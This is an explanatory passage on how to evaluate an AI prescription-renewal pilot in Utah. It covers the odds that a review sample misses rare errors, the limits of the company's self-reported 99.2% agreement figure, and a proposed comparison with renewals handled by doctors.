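Reviewing 250 renewals can reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. If the system makes a serious error in one renewal in 100, there is an 8% chance that none of the 250 contains one. At one in 500, the chance is 61%. These figures assume that the doctors notice every error. If they catch only a third, as in Biro's experiment, they have a 43% chance of seeing no errors at a true rate of one in 100. Doctors therefore need to keep checking a random sample after the system starts working alone.

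The best-known result predates the pilot. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans agreed with those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is the company's own figure, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. In urgent care, the system has to work out what is wrong with a patient who has new symptoms. With a renewal, the main danger is continuing a drug that is no longer suitable, for example because the patient's kidneys have deteriorated and nobody has repeated the blood test.

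To judge the pilot, Utah would have to compare patients in it with similar patients who renew their prescriptions through a doctor, because doctors also approve renewals in a hurry and some patients run out of medicine while they wait for an answer. The comparison should count missed blood tests, harmful renewals, hospital visits and days without medicine in both groups. It should also count patients whom the system wrongly refused, because they may have stopped treatment without telling anyone.
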